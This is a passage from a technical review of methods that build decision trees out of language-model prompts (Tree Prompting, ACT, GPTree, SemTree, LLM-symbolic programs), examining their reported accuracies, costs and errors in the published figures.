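With every model in the table, a single tree has a higher average than either ensemble of prompts and makes less than a quarter as many calls. Boosted trees score 1.1 to 1.7 points higher than a single tree on average. With GPT-2 Large, the 1.7-point gain takes about 28 extra calls per text, which few users would think worthwhile unless calls were very cheap.

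The tree's lead over the greedy ensemble is smaller with stronger models, falling from 8.9 points with GPT-2 Small and 7.3 with GPT-2 Large to 2.5 with GPT-J and 3.4 with Llama-2 7B. Better models may respond more consistently to different prompts, which would leave a tree fewer errors to correct. Current models may therefore not show a similar gain.

The few-shot baseline is weak and erratic. On IMDB, where guessing would score about 50%, a single prompt scored 22.1% with GPT-2 Medium and 96.9% with GPT-2 XL. The second figure is higher than any other IMDB result in the table, including those for the much stronger Llama-2. Neither figure is a believable estimate of what a single prompt can do. Someone with thousands of labelled texts would also not use a random prompt, since they could try all 40, keep the best one, and still make only one call per text.

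The appendix includes a comparison closer to that, covering four datasets and five models, with the single prompt and the tree both drawn from the same 40 instructions. The average ROC AUC was 0.68 to 0.75 for the single prompt, depending on the model, and 0.83 to 0.87 for the tree. The gap is large, but ROC AUC may favour the tree because it gives credit for fine distinctions between more and less likely positives. The class shares in the tree's leaves provide these distinctions, while a single prompt gives only two levels if the program reads only its yes or no.

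### How much the number of labels matters

For a single tree, the results table in Morris and colleagues' paper doesn't support their claim that Tree Prompting outperforms the ensembles on almost all datasets. With Llama-2 7B, one tree beats the best of the three alternatives on five datasets, ties on one and loses on seven. With GPT-2 Large, it wins on seven and loses on six. Most of the losses are small, and roughly matching 40 calls with seven or eight is still a good result, though the tree's advantage is more in using fewer calls than in accuracy.

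Much of the single tree's average lead over boosting comes from one dataset, DBPedia, which has 14 labels. With GPT-2 Large, boosting scored 25.0% on DBPedia, while the tree scored 91.0%. Over the other 12 datasets, boosting averages 75.7% and the tree 76.5%, so the tree's lead shrinks from 5.8 points to 0.8. Boosting also did badly on TREC, which has six labels. With both datasets excluded, boosting is slightly ahead of the tree, by 77.2% to 76.5% with GPT-2 Large and by 83.6% to 83.3% with Llama-2 7B.

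Morris and colleagues attribute the failure to the large number of classes but do not explain the mechanism. The problem seems to lie in how the boosting was set up, since on DBPedia a single prompt with Llama-2 7B scored 94.0%, while boosting with up to 40 prompts scored 21.5%. One possible cause is that scikit-learn's version of AdaBoost uses trees with only one test by default. Such a tree has two leaves, so it can predict at most two of the 14 labels, and a combination of many such trees may still cover the labels poorly. A boosting method that counted the label each prompt produced as a vote would be a fairer baseline.

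The greedy ensemble does not have this weakness, and the tree's advantage over it also depends on the number of labels. With Llama-2 7B, the tree beats the greedy ensemble on all six datasets with more than two labels, by 14 points on financial news. On the seven datasets with two labels, it does better on two and worse on five. A vote over two labels works quite well when most prompts are better than chance. With more labels, different prompts may confuse different pairs of labels, and a tree can follow a doubtful guess between two labels with a prompt that separates them.

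A tree cannot help when no prompt in the pool works. On SUBJ, where the task is to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, the tree, the boosted trees and boosting all scored 50.4% with GPT-2 Small, which is chance. With GPT-2 Medium, the tree reached 76.2%. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, no method exceeded 60% with any model smaller than Llama-2.

### Errors in the published figures

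The accuracies that the main table gives for trees with GPT-2 XL almost certainly belong to GPT-2 Medium. For a single tree, the two models' rows have the same 13 accuracies, to the decimal place, and the rows for boosted trees match in the same way. Only the numbers of calls differ. The duplicated accuracies fit the other results for GPT-2 Medium. On SST2, for example, the duplicated figure for a single tree is 83.6%, while boosting without trees scored 85.8% with GPT-2 Medium and 91.7% with GPT-2 XL. The true results for trees with GPT-2 XL are therefore missing, and the published average of 75.3% does not measure that model's performance.

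The text also gives GPT-2 Small an average of 44.3% for few-shot prompting and 60.5% for Tree Prompting, while the table has 45.6% and 66.7%. The table's averages match its 13 columns, so they are the ones to use. The figures in the text may be left over from an earlier draft. They understate the gain from Tree Prompting, which is 16.2 points in the text and 21.1 in the table.

Some smaller slips affect how to read the experiment:

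- The text says that boosted trees need 5.7 times as many calls as a single tree. That is the ratio for GPT-2 Medium. For the other models it lies between 3.6 and 5.5.
- The text describes two charts as showing accuracy, but their axes are labelled ROC AUC. One plots results against the number of calls and the other against the amount of training data.
- The list of models leaves out Llama-2 7B, which appears in the table.
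- The table's caption mentions 128 examples per class for building a prompt. GPT-2 could not read that many at once, and the appendix omits some results because even five examples were too long. The 128 are probably the set from which the program drew the examples for each prompt.

The version published at EMNLP in December 2023 does not correct the GPT-2 XL rows or the averages in the text, and the conference's online record lists no correction. The paper lists John Morris first and credits him and Chandan Singh equally. The online record lists Singh first, so some later work cites the paper under Singh's name.

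### Small training sets and large pools

A prompt can easily look useful by chance, as the eight film reviews show. After the first split, each branch holds four reviews, one of which has a different label from the other three. If a prompt's answers were coin tosses, it would separate that review from the other three with a probability of 2/16, or one in eight. With three such prompts left in the pool, the chance that at least one does so is 33%. With 39 left, it is over 99%. A large pool would therefore almost always produce a perfect tree for these eight reviews, even if every answer after the first prompt were random.

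More data reduces the problem. Among 40 columns of coin tosses, the best will typically match the labels of about 62% of the texts in a balanced set of 100, but only about 51% in a set of 10,000. The lower nodes are still fitted to very few texts, since halving 1,000 texts eight times leaves about four per group, as few as in the example above. Morris and colleagues recommend using larger training sets and limiting the size of the tree relative to the data.

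Tree Prompting measured the effect of training-set size on boosted trees across five datasets, using GPT-2 and ten instruction prompts. On three of the datasets (FPB, IMDB and MR), the trees did worse than the ensembles of prompts when training data was scarce and overtook them as it grew. The differences were small. All the results for IMDB lie within a few hundredths of ROC AUC of each other, as do those for MR. The pool had only ten prompts, and a larger one would probably need more data.

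Results were mixed on CB, the smallest dataset in the main experiment, which has 250 training texts. With GPT-2 Large, a single tree scored 58.9%, behind the greedy ensemble at 66.1% and boosting at 65.5%. With GPT-2 Medium, it beat both. The scores are consistent with a test set of only 56 texts. If so, the seven-point gap between the tree and the greedy ensemble is a difference of four texts, which is too few to support firm conclusions about small training sets.

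Few-shot prompts have a further problem when data is scarce, because their examples come from the same training set that CART uses to evaluate them. Unless the program excludes those examples from the evaluation, the model can copy their labels from the prompt, which makes the prompt look more accurate than it is. A few copied labels could distort the evaluation when there are only 250 texts, but not when there are 120,000.

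### Running a tree with a different model

Morris and colleagues measured how much a fitted tree depends on its answering model. They fitted trees with each of five models (GPT-J and the four sizes of GPT-2), then ran every tree with each of the other models. As in the comparison with single prompts, the scores are ROC AUC averaged over four datasets.

With GPT-J answering the prompts, trees fitted with GPT-J scored 0.85, and trees fitted with any of the four GPT-2 models scored 0.72. Across all 20 pairs in which a tree was fitted with one model and run on another, the tree scored 0.07 to 0.15 lower than one fitted for the model in use. In every pair, it still beat a single prompt chosen for the model it was fitted with. For someone changing models, a single prompt chosen afresh for the new model is the more useful comparison. On GPT-J, that prompt scored 0.70, only 0.02 below the trees fitted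 with GPT-2 models.

Changing the model therefore removes most of the tree's benefit until someone refits it, which requires running the whole pool of prompts on the training texts again. An ordinary update may reduce accuracy less, because these models differ more from one another than two releases of the same model usually do, but a user would have to test this.

### Tree of Thoughts

Tree Prompting is easy to confuse with Tree of Thoughts, another 2023 method. Tree of Thoughts is for problems that take several steps, such as combining four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. The model proposes a few possible first steps, judges which look promising, continues from those, and backtracks when a line of steps fails. The tree records this search, so each problem gets a new tree, and the method uses no labelled examples.

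Tree Prompting does its search during training. Afterwards the prompts and branches are fixed, and every text passes through the same tree. Morris and colleagues contrast this with Tree of Thoughts, and add that its prompts change with the results higher up the tree. A person can inspect a fitted classification tree before it makes any decisions, whereas a search tree does not exist until the model has started on the problem.

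### Tests with newer models

There appears to be no published replication of Tree Prompting with models from 2025 or 2026, and the later designs did not use it as a baseline. *Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2024), which introduced LLM-symbolic programs, compared its method with prompt-optimization tools and two kinds of tree for images. Grari and colleagues tested ACT against six other methods.

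One of those six is fairly close to Tree Prompting. A language model lists concepts that seem relevant to the task and marks each text as having or lacking each concept, and CART then fits a shallow tree to the marks. As in Tree Prompting, the columns are fixed before the tree is grown, but these columns describe the content of a text, while most prompts in Tree Prompting elicit the label directly. Grari and colleagues ran this baseline with four small models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Qwen3 4B, and compared it with a single instruction prompt that had the model reason step by step. The figures are average accuracies over the four models.

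| Dataset | Single prompt | Tree on tagged concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis accounts | 62.3 | 64.7 |
| Bank customers who leave | 49.8 | 55.8 |
| Spam | 89.4 | 73.0 |
| Attempts to bypass a model's safety rules | 84.5 | 75.1 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 94.1 | 58.1 |

The tree helps a little on the two tasks where the single prompt does poorly and hurts badly on the three where it does well. On film reviews, a tree of few-shot prompts with the much older GPT-J reached 93.1% in the 2023 experiment. The test samples differ, but a gap of 35 points is too large for that to explain. The most likely reason is the choice of columns. When each prompt in the pool guesses whether a review is positive, the columns already roughly contain the answer and the tree only has to refine it, whereas a list of concepts may leave the answer out. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the concept tree for film reviews had an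 accuracy of 50.0% and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 66.7%, exactly what a classifier gets on a balanced set by labelling every review positive.

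## Writing a new question at each node during training

CART can only split on the questions in its pool, so it produces a poor tree when the pool leaves out the useful ones, as happened with the concept tree on film reviews. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about classical trees, whose splits can be no better than the features already in the dataset.

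The problem is worse lower in the tree. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 patient accounts reach the same node after three questions, half of them from patients with tuberculosis, and that one detail separates the two halves perfectly. Someone who writes the question pool after reading a random sample of 50 accounts will see about two of the 40 and has no reason to ask about that detail. A model that writes the question at the node can compare the two halves directly.

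Several methods therefore write questions while the tree grows, using the examples that have reached each node. The drawback is that the program has to run each new question on the node's examples to measure how well the question splits them.

### Prompt search in Tree Prompting

Morris and colleagues describe a variant of Tree Prompting that uses "dynamic prompts". At each node, the program runs iPrompt, a search method that Chandan Singh and others published in 2023. A writing model proposes candidate prompts, and iPrompt ranks them roughly by how well they lead a model to the right outputs on the node's data. The program then keeps the candidate that best splits the node's examples.

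The model that writes the prompts can differ from the one that answers them. In a tree for film reviews, GPT-4 suggested the prompts and the much smaller GPT-J answered them, so GPT-4 was needed only during training. The main text of the paper gives no accuracy for trees built this way, so it is unclear whether they are more accurate than trees that use a fixed pool of prompts. They take more computation to train because each node needs its own search, and a full tree of depth 4 has 15 nodes.

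### How ACT writes and revises a question

ACT begins every node with the same question: "Based on the provided example, does it belong to the positive class?" The question does not define the positive class, so the first split is close to arbitrary. Grari and colleagues chose this start so that the questions would come from the training data rather than from the model's existing associations with the task. Each round of revision has five steps.

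1. The answering model answers the current question for every training example at the node, and the program divides the examples into a "yes" group and a "no" group.
2. The program computes the weighted Gini impurity of the two groups.
3. In each group, the program counts an answer as correct if it matches the label, with "yes" standing for the positive class. It shows the writing model up to 50 correct and 50 incorrect examples and asks which one or two characteristics tell them apart. The "yes" and "no" groups get separate feedback.
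4. The writing model combines the question, the impurity and both pieces of feedback into a diagnosis of what is wrong with the question.
5. TextGrad, a tool for refining prompts that Yuksekgonul and colleagues published in 2024, turns the diagnosis into an editing instruction and applies it to produce a new question.

After a set number of rounds, usually 10 or 20, the program keeps the question with the lowest impurity on the node's training examples. It then repeats the process in each of the two groups, using the same kinds of stopping rules as CART.

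TextGrad takes its name from gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error (the gradient), then adjusts the weights accordingly. TextGrad replaces the gradient with written criticism and the adjustment with a rewrite. The program keeps the earlier questions and can go back to them, which matters because a rewrite may not lower the impurity.

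Further instructions keep the questions readable. A question must allow a yes/no answer, use at most two "and"s or "or"s, and avoid vague words such as "might". Each revision must also differ significantly from the previous question and mention at least one new characteristic. This encourages variety, but a question with one badly chosen word may never get the small correction it needs.

Each round at a node takes one short call per example, plus five longer calls in total for the feedback and the rewrite. Each example reaches at most one node per level, so a tree of depth 3 with 600 training examples and 10 rounds per node takes at most 18,000 short calls. Running a fixed pool of 40 prompts on the same examples would take 24,000.

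### One node through two revisions

Grari and colleagues trace one node of a decision tree for tuberculosis. The neutral question gives a weighted impurity of 0.495, barely better than the 0.5 of an even mix. In the "yes" group, the writing model finds that patients with tuberculosis often describe severe symptoms such as coughing blood, weight loss and shortness of breath, while the others have itchy eyes or a mild sore throat. In the "no" group, the patients with tuberculosis whom the question missed report similar severe symptoms.

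The first revision is therefore about severe systemic symptoms, with coughing blood, weight loss and high fever as examples, and it lowers impurity to 0.470. The writing model's next round of feedback is that this question is too broad, because coughing up blood is the most specific sign and fever and weight loss do too little to separate the classes. The second revision is "Does this example show evidence of coughing up blood?", with an impurity of 0.468.

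Almost all the improvement comes from the first revision. If the two groups were equal in size, an impurity of 0.495 would mean that about 55% of one group and 45% of the other had tuberculosis, and 0.468 would mean 63% and 37%. With 300 accounts in each group, one or two patients switching groups would produce the step from 0.470 to 0.468.

The diagnosis can also be wrong. Here the writing model recommended dropping weight loss, but the root question in the published tree is about "coughing up blood or weight loss". The trace and the published tree may come from different runs. A bad diagnosis usually wastes a round without making the tree worse, because the program measures the impurity of each question before choosing one.

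### Accuracy against other prompting methods

Grari and colleagues tested ACT on the five tasks in the concept-tree comparison, using GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B. Four of the tasks use balanced samples of 600 training and 600 test texts. The fifth, on attempts to bypass a model's safety rules, has 923 training and 249 test texts.

Two of the baselines optimize prompts. DSPy, a library for building programs out of model calls, searches for a good few-shot prompt with up to eight worked examples. TextGrad on its own refines one instruction 36 times. Both start from a task description, which ACT does not receive. A third baseline, RuleFit, uses no language model and learns a weighted set of if-then rules about word weights. The table gives average accuracy over the four models, except for RuleFit.

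| Dataset | DSPy | TextGrad | ACT, depth 3, 10 rounds | ACT, best setting | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis accounts | 65.1 | 64.4 | 68.6 | 72.8 | 80.2 |
| Bank customers who leave | 54.1 | 53.4 | 58.3 | 65.2 | 63.0 |
| Spam | 97.2 | 96.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| Attempts to bypass safety rules | 90.4 | 91.4 | 86.4 | 93.4 | 96.8 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 95.2 | 94.7 | 93.9 | 95.1 | 75.2 |
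| *Average* | 80.4 | 80.0 | 81.2 | 85.1 | 82.4 |

In the paper's main result, ACT beats DSPy by 4.7 points and TextGrad by 5.1. These leads depend on using the best ACT setting for each dataset, and Grari and colleagues do not explain how they chose those settings. With depth 3 and 10 rounds on every dataset, ACT leads DSPy by only 0.8 points.

About four fifths of the larger lead over DSPy comes from the tuberculosis accounts and the bank customers. General knowledge probably helps little on these two tasks. A model's training data may cover the symptoms of tuberculosis but not which of them distinguish it from allergic sinusitis in this dataset, and it is unlikely to show which customers left one bank. The labelled examples supply that information. On film reviews, the models already do well with one prompt, and ACT adds nothing.

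RuleFit beats the ACT average on two tasks without any language-model calls, although ACT with GPT-4.1 Mini beats RuleFit on all five. Grari and colleagues turned each row of the bank table into a short text, but they didn't run CART on the original columns. If CART scored above 65% there, there would be little reason to use a language model for that task.

In the spam task, emails passed through an average of only 1.14 questions in the depth-3 trees, so at most 14% of them needed a second question. Most of the advantage over TextGrad must therefore come from a better first question rather than from branching.

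The paper also varies the settings one at a time. On the tuberculosis accounts with GPT-4.1 Nano, accuracy fell when the depth increased from 5 to 6, and extra rounds helped little after the first 10 to 20. Showing the writing model 50 examples of each kind instead of 5 raised accuracy from 65.8% to 70.3% at depth 4 but made no clear difference at depth 3. The paper includes no user study. It also has no experiment that removes the written feedback and keeps only the impurity score, so the results don't show how much the feedback contributes.

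Grari and colleagues argue that ACT gains more from stronger models than other methods. On the tuberculosis accounts, depth-3 trees with 20 rounds improved from 67.2% with GPT-4.1 Nano to 76.2% with Mini and 81.8% with the full GPT-4.1, while DSPy and TextGrad showed no upward trend. But on the bank data, every method improved with each larger model, and a plain prompt gained 8.7 points between Nano and the full model, compared with 5.5 for ACT with 20 rounds.

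### Tying "yes" to the positive class

Swapping the "yes" and "no" answers doesn't change a split's impurity, but ACT's feedback treats "yes" as a prediction of the positive class. Suppose a node has 100 accounts, half of them from patients with tuberculosis, the positive class, and the question is whether the patient has an itchy nose. The answer is yes for 45 patients with sinusitis and 5 with tuberculosis. The split is excellent, with an impurity of 0.18, but the feedback step counts 90 of the 100 answers as errors and prompts the writing model to explain them.

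The question stays on the list of candidates, and the program can still select it at the end. The published tuberculosis tree includes one such question, about an itchy or runny nose. But the next revision starts from unwarranted criticism of the question. Grari and colleagues acknowledge that the correspondence is artificial and that it makes questions about the absence of something harder to obtain. They kept it because the writing model made better use of feedback about right and wrong predictions than of feedback that contrasted the two branches, but they give no figures for that comparison. The program could swap the meanings of "yes" and "no" whenever most answers at a node count as errors, but they do not report trying this.

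The scoring may also push questions towards the label itself. The writing model has nothing to criticise only when a question gets a yes for every positive example and a no for every negative one, and the most direct such question is "Is this email spam?" A tree with that root would be little more than a single optimized prompt, and the root would not show why an email counted as spam. The short paths on the spam data are consistent with this, but the evidence is mixed, because the questions in the published spam tree are about promotional content, writing quality and intent. Tree Prompting's dynamic variant has the same tendency, since "Yes" and "No" stand for positive and negative in its film-review tree.

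### Choosing the question by training impurity

ACT picks the question that did best on the same examples the writing model used to compose it. This does little harm at the root, where there are hundreds of examples. But a balanced tree of depth 4 with 600 training texts has only about 75 for each of its lowest questions. If the answers to 20 questions were all coin tosses, the best question would typically lower the impurity of 75 evenly mixed texts from 0.50 to 0.47, compared with about 0.496 for 600 texts. The drop to 0.47 is as large as the one from the question about coughing up blood in the trace.

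Successive revisions resemble each other, so 20 rounds amount to fewer than 20 independent tries. But the model that writes the questions is given labelled examples from the node, so unlike a coin toss, it can tailor a question to their peculiarities.

Grari and colleagues also ran ACT, with 10 rounds per node, on the larger set of tuberculosis accounts they used to test CART at different depths.

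| Depth | Gemma 3 4B, training | Gemma 3 4B, test | GPT-4.1 Nano, training | GPT-4.1 Nano, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73.6 | 72.6 | 74.9 | 72.7 |
| 5 | 74.8 | 72.8 | 75.8 | 73.7 |
| 8 | 81.4 | 71.9 | 80.2 | 73.4 |

Going from depth 5 to depth 8 raises accuracy by 4 to 7 points on the training accounts but slightly lowers it on the test accounts. The paper nevertheless claims that larger training sets let ACT benefit from deeper trees without the overfitting found on small samples. The F1 score partly supports this, since it rose for both models at depth 8, from 52.7 to 59.4 with Gemma. The claim fits the bank data better, where a depth-8 tree with Gemma scored 82.6% in training and 82.7% in testing, though always predicting that a customer will stay would score 80.5%.

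Choosing the question on held-out examples would reduce the bias, but it needs more data than these experiments had. Most of the smaller samples had 100 validation texts, which would leave about 12 for each of the lowest nodes of a depth-4 tree. A larger minimum group size would be easier to apply.

### GPTree: many candidates and an expert editor

*GPTree* (Xiong, Ihlamur and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for predicting which startup founders will succeed. The group comes from Oxford and Vela Research, which is linked to a venture-capital firm. In GPTree, a language model writes many questions at once and does not revise them. It first reads the data in batches of 250 and summarises what the successful founders have in common. Another call merges the summaries, and the model then writes up to three questions for each field of a founder's profile. The program computes the weighted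 Gini impurity of each split and keeps the one with the lowest. This procedure never scores a "yes" as right or wrong, so it avoids ACT's problem with the direction of the answer.

After training, an expert can collapse a node or have the program rebuild everything below it. The expert guides a rebuild with written advice, for example to consider whether the founder worked at a large technology company.

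The dataset has 9,892 founders, of whom 9.9% succeeded, meaning their company was sold, listed or funded at more than $500 million. Xiong and colleagues built ten trees with GPT-4o-mini and averaged the results over 20 combinations of validation and test data. Precision is the share of selected founders who succeeded, and recall is the share of successful founders the method selected. F0.5 combines the two and gives precision more weight.

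| Method | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one instruction | 15.7 | 14.5 | 15.5 |
| GPTree | 37.3 | 27.1 | 33.4 |
| GPTree with expert edits | 40.8 | 23.4 | 33.2 |

The trees clearly beat the single prompt, which used no training data. The expert edits did not improve the trees overall, because they raised precision but lowered recall. F0.5 did rise from 35.4 to 37.3 on the validation data the experts worked with, so the edits seem to have overfitted that data, as an automatic search can. Results also varied widely between runs, with the precision of the unedited trees ranging from 19.9% to 51.4%.

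The abstract reports a precision of 7.8%, compared with 3.1% to 5.6% for the best human investors. This is the 40.8% figure rescaled to an industry where only 1.9% of founders succeed. The paper's stated divisor is 5.5, which would give 7.4%, while 7.8% comes from dividing by 5.2, the ratio of the 9.9% and 1.9% success rates. Neither division is right, because precision does not fall in proportion to the success rate. If the method still selected the same share of successful founders and the same share of unsuccessful ones, precision would be about 10.8%.

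The comparison with investors is also doubtful because the founders in the dataset may differ from those investors choose among, and because a model trained in the 2020s may have read about companies from 2010 to 2016 that became famous. A later venture-capital paper, *From Limited Data to Rare-event Prediction* (2025), reports a precision of 9.4 times the baseline for GPTree. That matches the 17.9% Xiong and colleagues report for a private version, which they refined heavily by hand and did not cross-validate.

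GPTree needs plenty of data because its language model derives questions from raw examples. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Prompts to Trees* that a few noisy examples could bias those questions. Their method, for tabular data, returns to a fixed pool of rules. A language model is given only the column names and types and writes simple rules such as "age ≥ 20", which the program then arranges into a tree by Gini impurity on a small labelled set. The nodes of the finished tree are ordinary tests rather than prompts, so it classifies without a language model.

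### Trees built from a list of labels

A writing model can also build a tree from definitions of the labels, without a labelled training set. *A Fully Automated Pipeline for Conversational Discourse Annotation* (Petukhova and Kochmar, 2025) does this for a scheme of 32 labels that describe what a speaker is doing in a conversation, such as greeting someone or asking for clarification. GPT-4 receives a table of label names, definitions and examples, and writes a question that divides the labels into groups. For example, "Is this the beginning of a conversation?" would separate openings from everything else. The program repeats this within each group until every leaf has one label.

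Unlike ACT, which splits examples and measures the result, this method splits labels and has no measurement for correcting a bad question. In one tree, GPT-4 put greetings under a branch for requests for information. An utterance that takes the wrong branch at the root cannot reach its correct leaf. Each leaf's label is also fixed in advance, so it does not reflect how the answering model tends to respond, as a majority label does.

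The method improved when Petukhova and Kochmar gave GPT-4 the frequency of each label and told it to split off any label that was much more common than the rest. They scored the trees by macro F1, the average F1 over all labels, on 189 utterances.

| Tree | Who answers | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | Crowd workers (full set of 1,030 utterances) | 0.46 |
| Written by people | GPT-3.5 | 0.43 |
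| GPT-4, yes/no questions | GPT-3.5 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4, guided by frequency | GPT-3.5 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4, guided by frequency | GPT-4o | 0.60 |

Petukhova and Kochmar conclude that their best configuration can outperform both the handmade tree and human annotators. However, its score fell from 0.60 to 0.46 on a separate set of 165 utterances, level with the crowd workers. More importantly, the table has no result for GPT-4o on the handmade tree. When GPT-3.5 answered the questions in both trees, the handmade tree scored 0.43 and the best automatic tree, which used open-ended questions, scored 0.23. The stronger answering model may therefore account for the whole advantage.

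The cost estimate also appears to mix two configurations. Petukhova and Kochmar estimate that the best approach costs $20.84 for the corpus of 64 dialogues. That equals $5.48 for building the tree plus $0.24 per dialogue, but $0.24 is their price for annotating with a simpler tree. At the $0.36 they give for frequency-guided trees, the total would be about $28.50, compared with $10.88 for crowd workers. The automatic method is still much faster, taking under an hour and a half instead of 31 hours.

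*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) found that this kind of decomposition can reduce accuracy. The task was to label why search results disagree, for instance because they express different opinions. Breaking the list of labels into yes/no questions made all 11 models significantly less accurate than asking one question with every label as an option. One model marked sources as compatible on almost any topic of opinion, so it mislabeled 89 of 102 conflicts of opinion. After the researchers reordered the questions to suit that model, its tree scored 63.5% and the single question 61.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The new order did not help any of the other models.

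### New questions from the whole tree's mistakes

*SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026) fits the tree to the answering model but writes new questions between fittings instead of at each node. The program begins with 12 questions and fits a tree to the model's answers. It runs that tree on a separate set of labelled cases, and a writing model reads the cases the tree got wrong and proposes eight more questions. The program then fits a new tree using the enlarged pool of questions. Because the mistakes come from cases outside the fitting set, a new question is less likely to reflect accidents of the data later used to score it.

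Each question also allows "unknown" as an answer and has written criteria for all three options. This suits the main test, ShARC, where the task is to apply a written rule to someone's situation and, if necessary, ask for more information. On 8,276 test cases, the tree built from the original 12 questions scored 64.4%, and one round of new questions raised this to 67.7%. The same model scored 68.2% when asked directly for the decision, so the tree roughly matched a single prompt while using three questions per case.

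A tree fitted to a different answering model scored only 47.9%. For the same question on 5,243 cases, one model returned "yes" 199 times and never returned "unknown", while the other returned "yes" 2,156 times and "unknown" 1,244 times.

Gao and colleagues also let a language model edit the finished tree by adding, rewording or deleting questions and rebuilding branches. The model is shown the new results after each change. An edit can add a question that the greedy search would not have chosen. They trained this editor by reinforcement learning, rewarding edits that improved the tree's score, with small penalties for longer paths and extra questions. Training raised the accuracy of the edited trees from 64.5% to 73.4% on 349 development cases, but the gain could be smaller on new test cases.

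## LLM-symbolic programs: learning rules and branches together

ACT puts one yes/no question at each node, whereas an LLM-symbolic program (LSP) puts a set of written rules there. The answering model uses these rules to predict one of the final labels, and further prompts on the branches then check that prediction and can change it. Wang and colleagues revised their 2024 preprint before publishing it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and several results differ between the two versions.

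### From neurosymbolic programs to prompts

LSPs adapt an older idea, the neurosymbolic program. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Chaudhuri, 2025) describes it as a function learned from data and represented as a program that uses symbolic operations and often neural networks. A person first defines a domain-specific language, a small set of operations and the ways to combine them. The learning algorithm then searches for a program in that language and fits any numbers the program contains.

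One program in Chaudhuri's survey detects when laboratory mice are sniffing each other. If the distance between two mice is small, the program reports a sniff. Otherwise it reports one only if the difference between their accelerations is small. Its accuracy is 0.87, compared with 0.89 for a recurrent neural network, which is much harder to interpret.

The mouse program depends on predefined functions for distance and acceleration. Photographs and paragraphs have no obvious equivalents, and replacing these functions with a general neural network would make the program opaque again. Wang and colleagues use a language model to compute them. A fixed model computes a different function for each instruction it receives, so they can search over instructions instead of training new neural modules.

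They consider the result interpretable because every instruction is in plain language. It is less interpretable than the mouse program, though, because the output still depends on how the answering model applies each instruction.

### The grammar of an LSP

The language has three parts:

α ::= x | switch({α = yᵢ : αᵢ}) | LLM(x, s)

A program α can take any of the forms on the right of the formula. The input x is a text or an image. LLM(x, s) sends x to the answering model with the instruction s and returns the label that the model predicts. The switch runs one program and, if the result is yᵢ, runs αᵢ next. Because α also appears inside the switch, programs can nest to any depth.

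A program for telling two bird species apart might look like this:

switch(LLM(x, s₀) = class_1 : LLM(x, s₁); class_2 : LLM(x, s₂))

Suppose the instruction s₀ is to answer class_1 if the tail has a yellow band and class_2 otherwise. A description that leaves out the tail then gets class_2, even if the bird belongs to class_1. That answer leads to s₂, which the writing model composed after reading training descriptions that had also received class_2. If s₂ has a rule that red tips on the wing feathers mean class_1, the program can still return the right label.

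A node with no rule for an input returns its parent's prediction. If there are k labels, a node can have up to k branches, and a branch with no further prompt returns the label already predicted. A program with only a root is a single prompt, so Wang and colleagues regard prompt optimization as the simplest case of their method.

Every node in an LSP predicts a label, so a wrong answer during training is always a real error, unlike in ACT. But an LSP's branches have less distinct meanings. A branch in the tuberculosis tree holds patients who reported a particular symptom, whereas a branch in an LSP holds all the examples that the parent's rules labelled class_2, including those they labelled wrongly.

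### The learning loop

Training starts from an empty program with all the labelled examples at the root. Each round has five steps.

1. The training code draws a batch of labelled examples and runs the current program on them, so that each example ends at a leaf.
2. It counts the wrong predictions at each leaf and selects the leaf with the most.
3. The writing model reads a random sample of the examples at that leaf, explains the patterns it sees and writes a rule for predicting the labels. Wang and colleagues call this step RuleSum. The training code repeats it with fresh samples to get several candidate instructions.
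4. It tests the candidates on the leaf's examples and keeps the best few. Each one yields a new version of the program, with that instruction at the leaf.
5. It compares all the versions on the training data and carries the best into the next round.

Beam search keeps several versions of the program as it grows. A root that looks best after one round may leave a mixture of examples on its branches, while a slightly worse root may leave groups that are easy to fix. CART would commit to the better-looking root immediately, but beam search can keep both and compare them again after each has grown another node.

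The main experiments keep four programs in the beam, and each produces up to four new versions per round. The search runs for at most four rounds, with up to eight candidate instructions at a time. If every program gets eight, four rounds produce at most 104 candidates, close to the limit of 100 that Wang and colleagues set for every method they compared. Each round adds one prompt to a program, so the finished programs are small, and most reach a final label within three prompts.

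To save model calls, the training code ranks programs with a bandit algorithm, which tests them on samples of 32 examples and runs more tests on the programs that look promising. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so an answer could change from one run to the next.

The batches hold 64 examples for text and only four for images, again to reduce cost. A leaf that receives a quarter of a text batch has 16 examples from which the writing model must find a rule. One of the image tasks has five creatures, so a batch of four images cannot include them all. As in ACT, the training code scores each candidate on the same examples the writing model used to write it, although the last step of the round checks the whole program against other training data.

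A larger sample would not necessarily produce better rules. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, used a similar loop in which a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reads up to 100 examples and writes rules as code. On their development tasks, increasing the sample to 200 or 400 raised the error by 0.3 to 0.4 points. Giving the model statistics computed by a program from all the training data improved accuracy. Their experiments suggest that when the model has to estimate such statistics by reading the examples, its estimates get worse as the sample grows. RuleSum supplies only the examples, so the model that writes its rules has to estimate how often each pattern goes with each label by reading them.

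### Choosing which leaf to expand

A leaf's error count depends on both its error rate and its size. Suppose one leaf gets 2 of its 3 examples wrong and another gets 12 of 40 wrong. Choosing the leaf with the lowest accuracy would favour the small one, where a perfect new prompt could correct only two examples, rather than the large one, where it could correct twelve. Choosing by error count avoids this.

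Wang and colleagues compared error count with accuracy and with random choice on DT-Hard, an artificial task, and on two tasks that use descriptions to distinguish bird species.

| How the training code chooses a leaf | DT-Hard | Waxwing | Waterthrush |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 70.5 | 62.2 | 61.7 |
| By accuracy | 80.3 | 66.1 | 54.4 |
| By number of errors | 96.8 | 65.8 | 62.5 |

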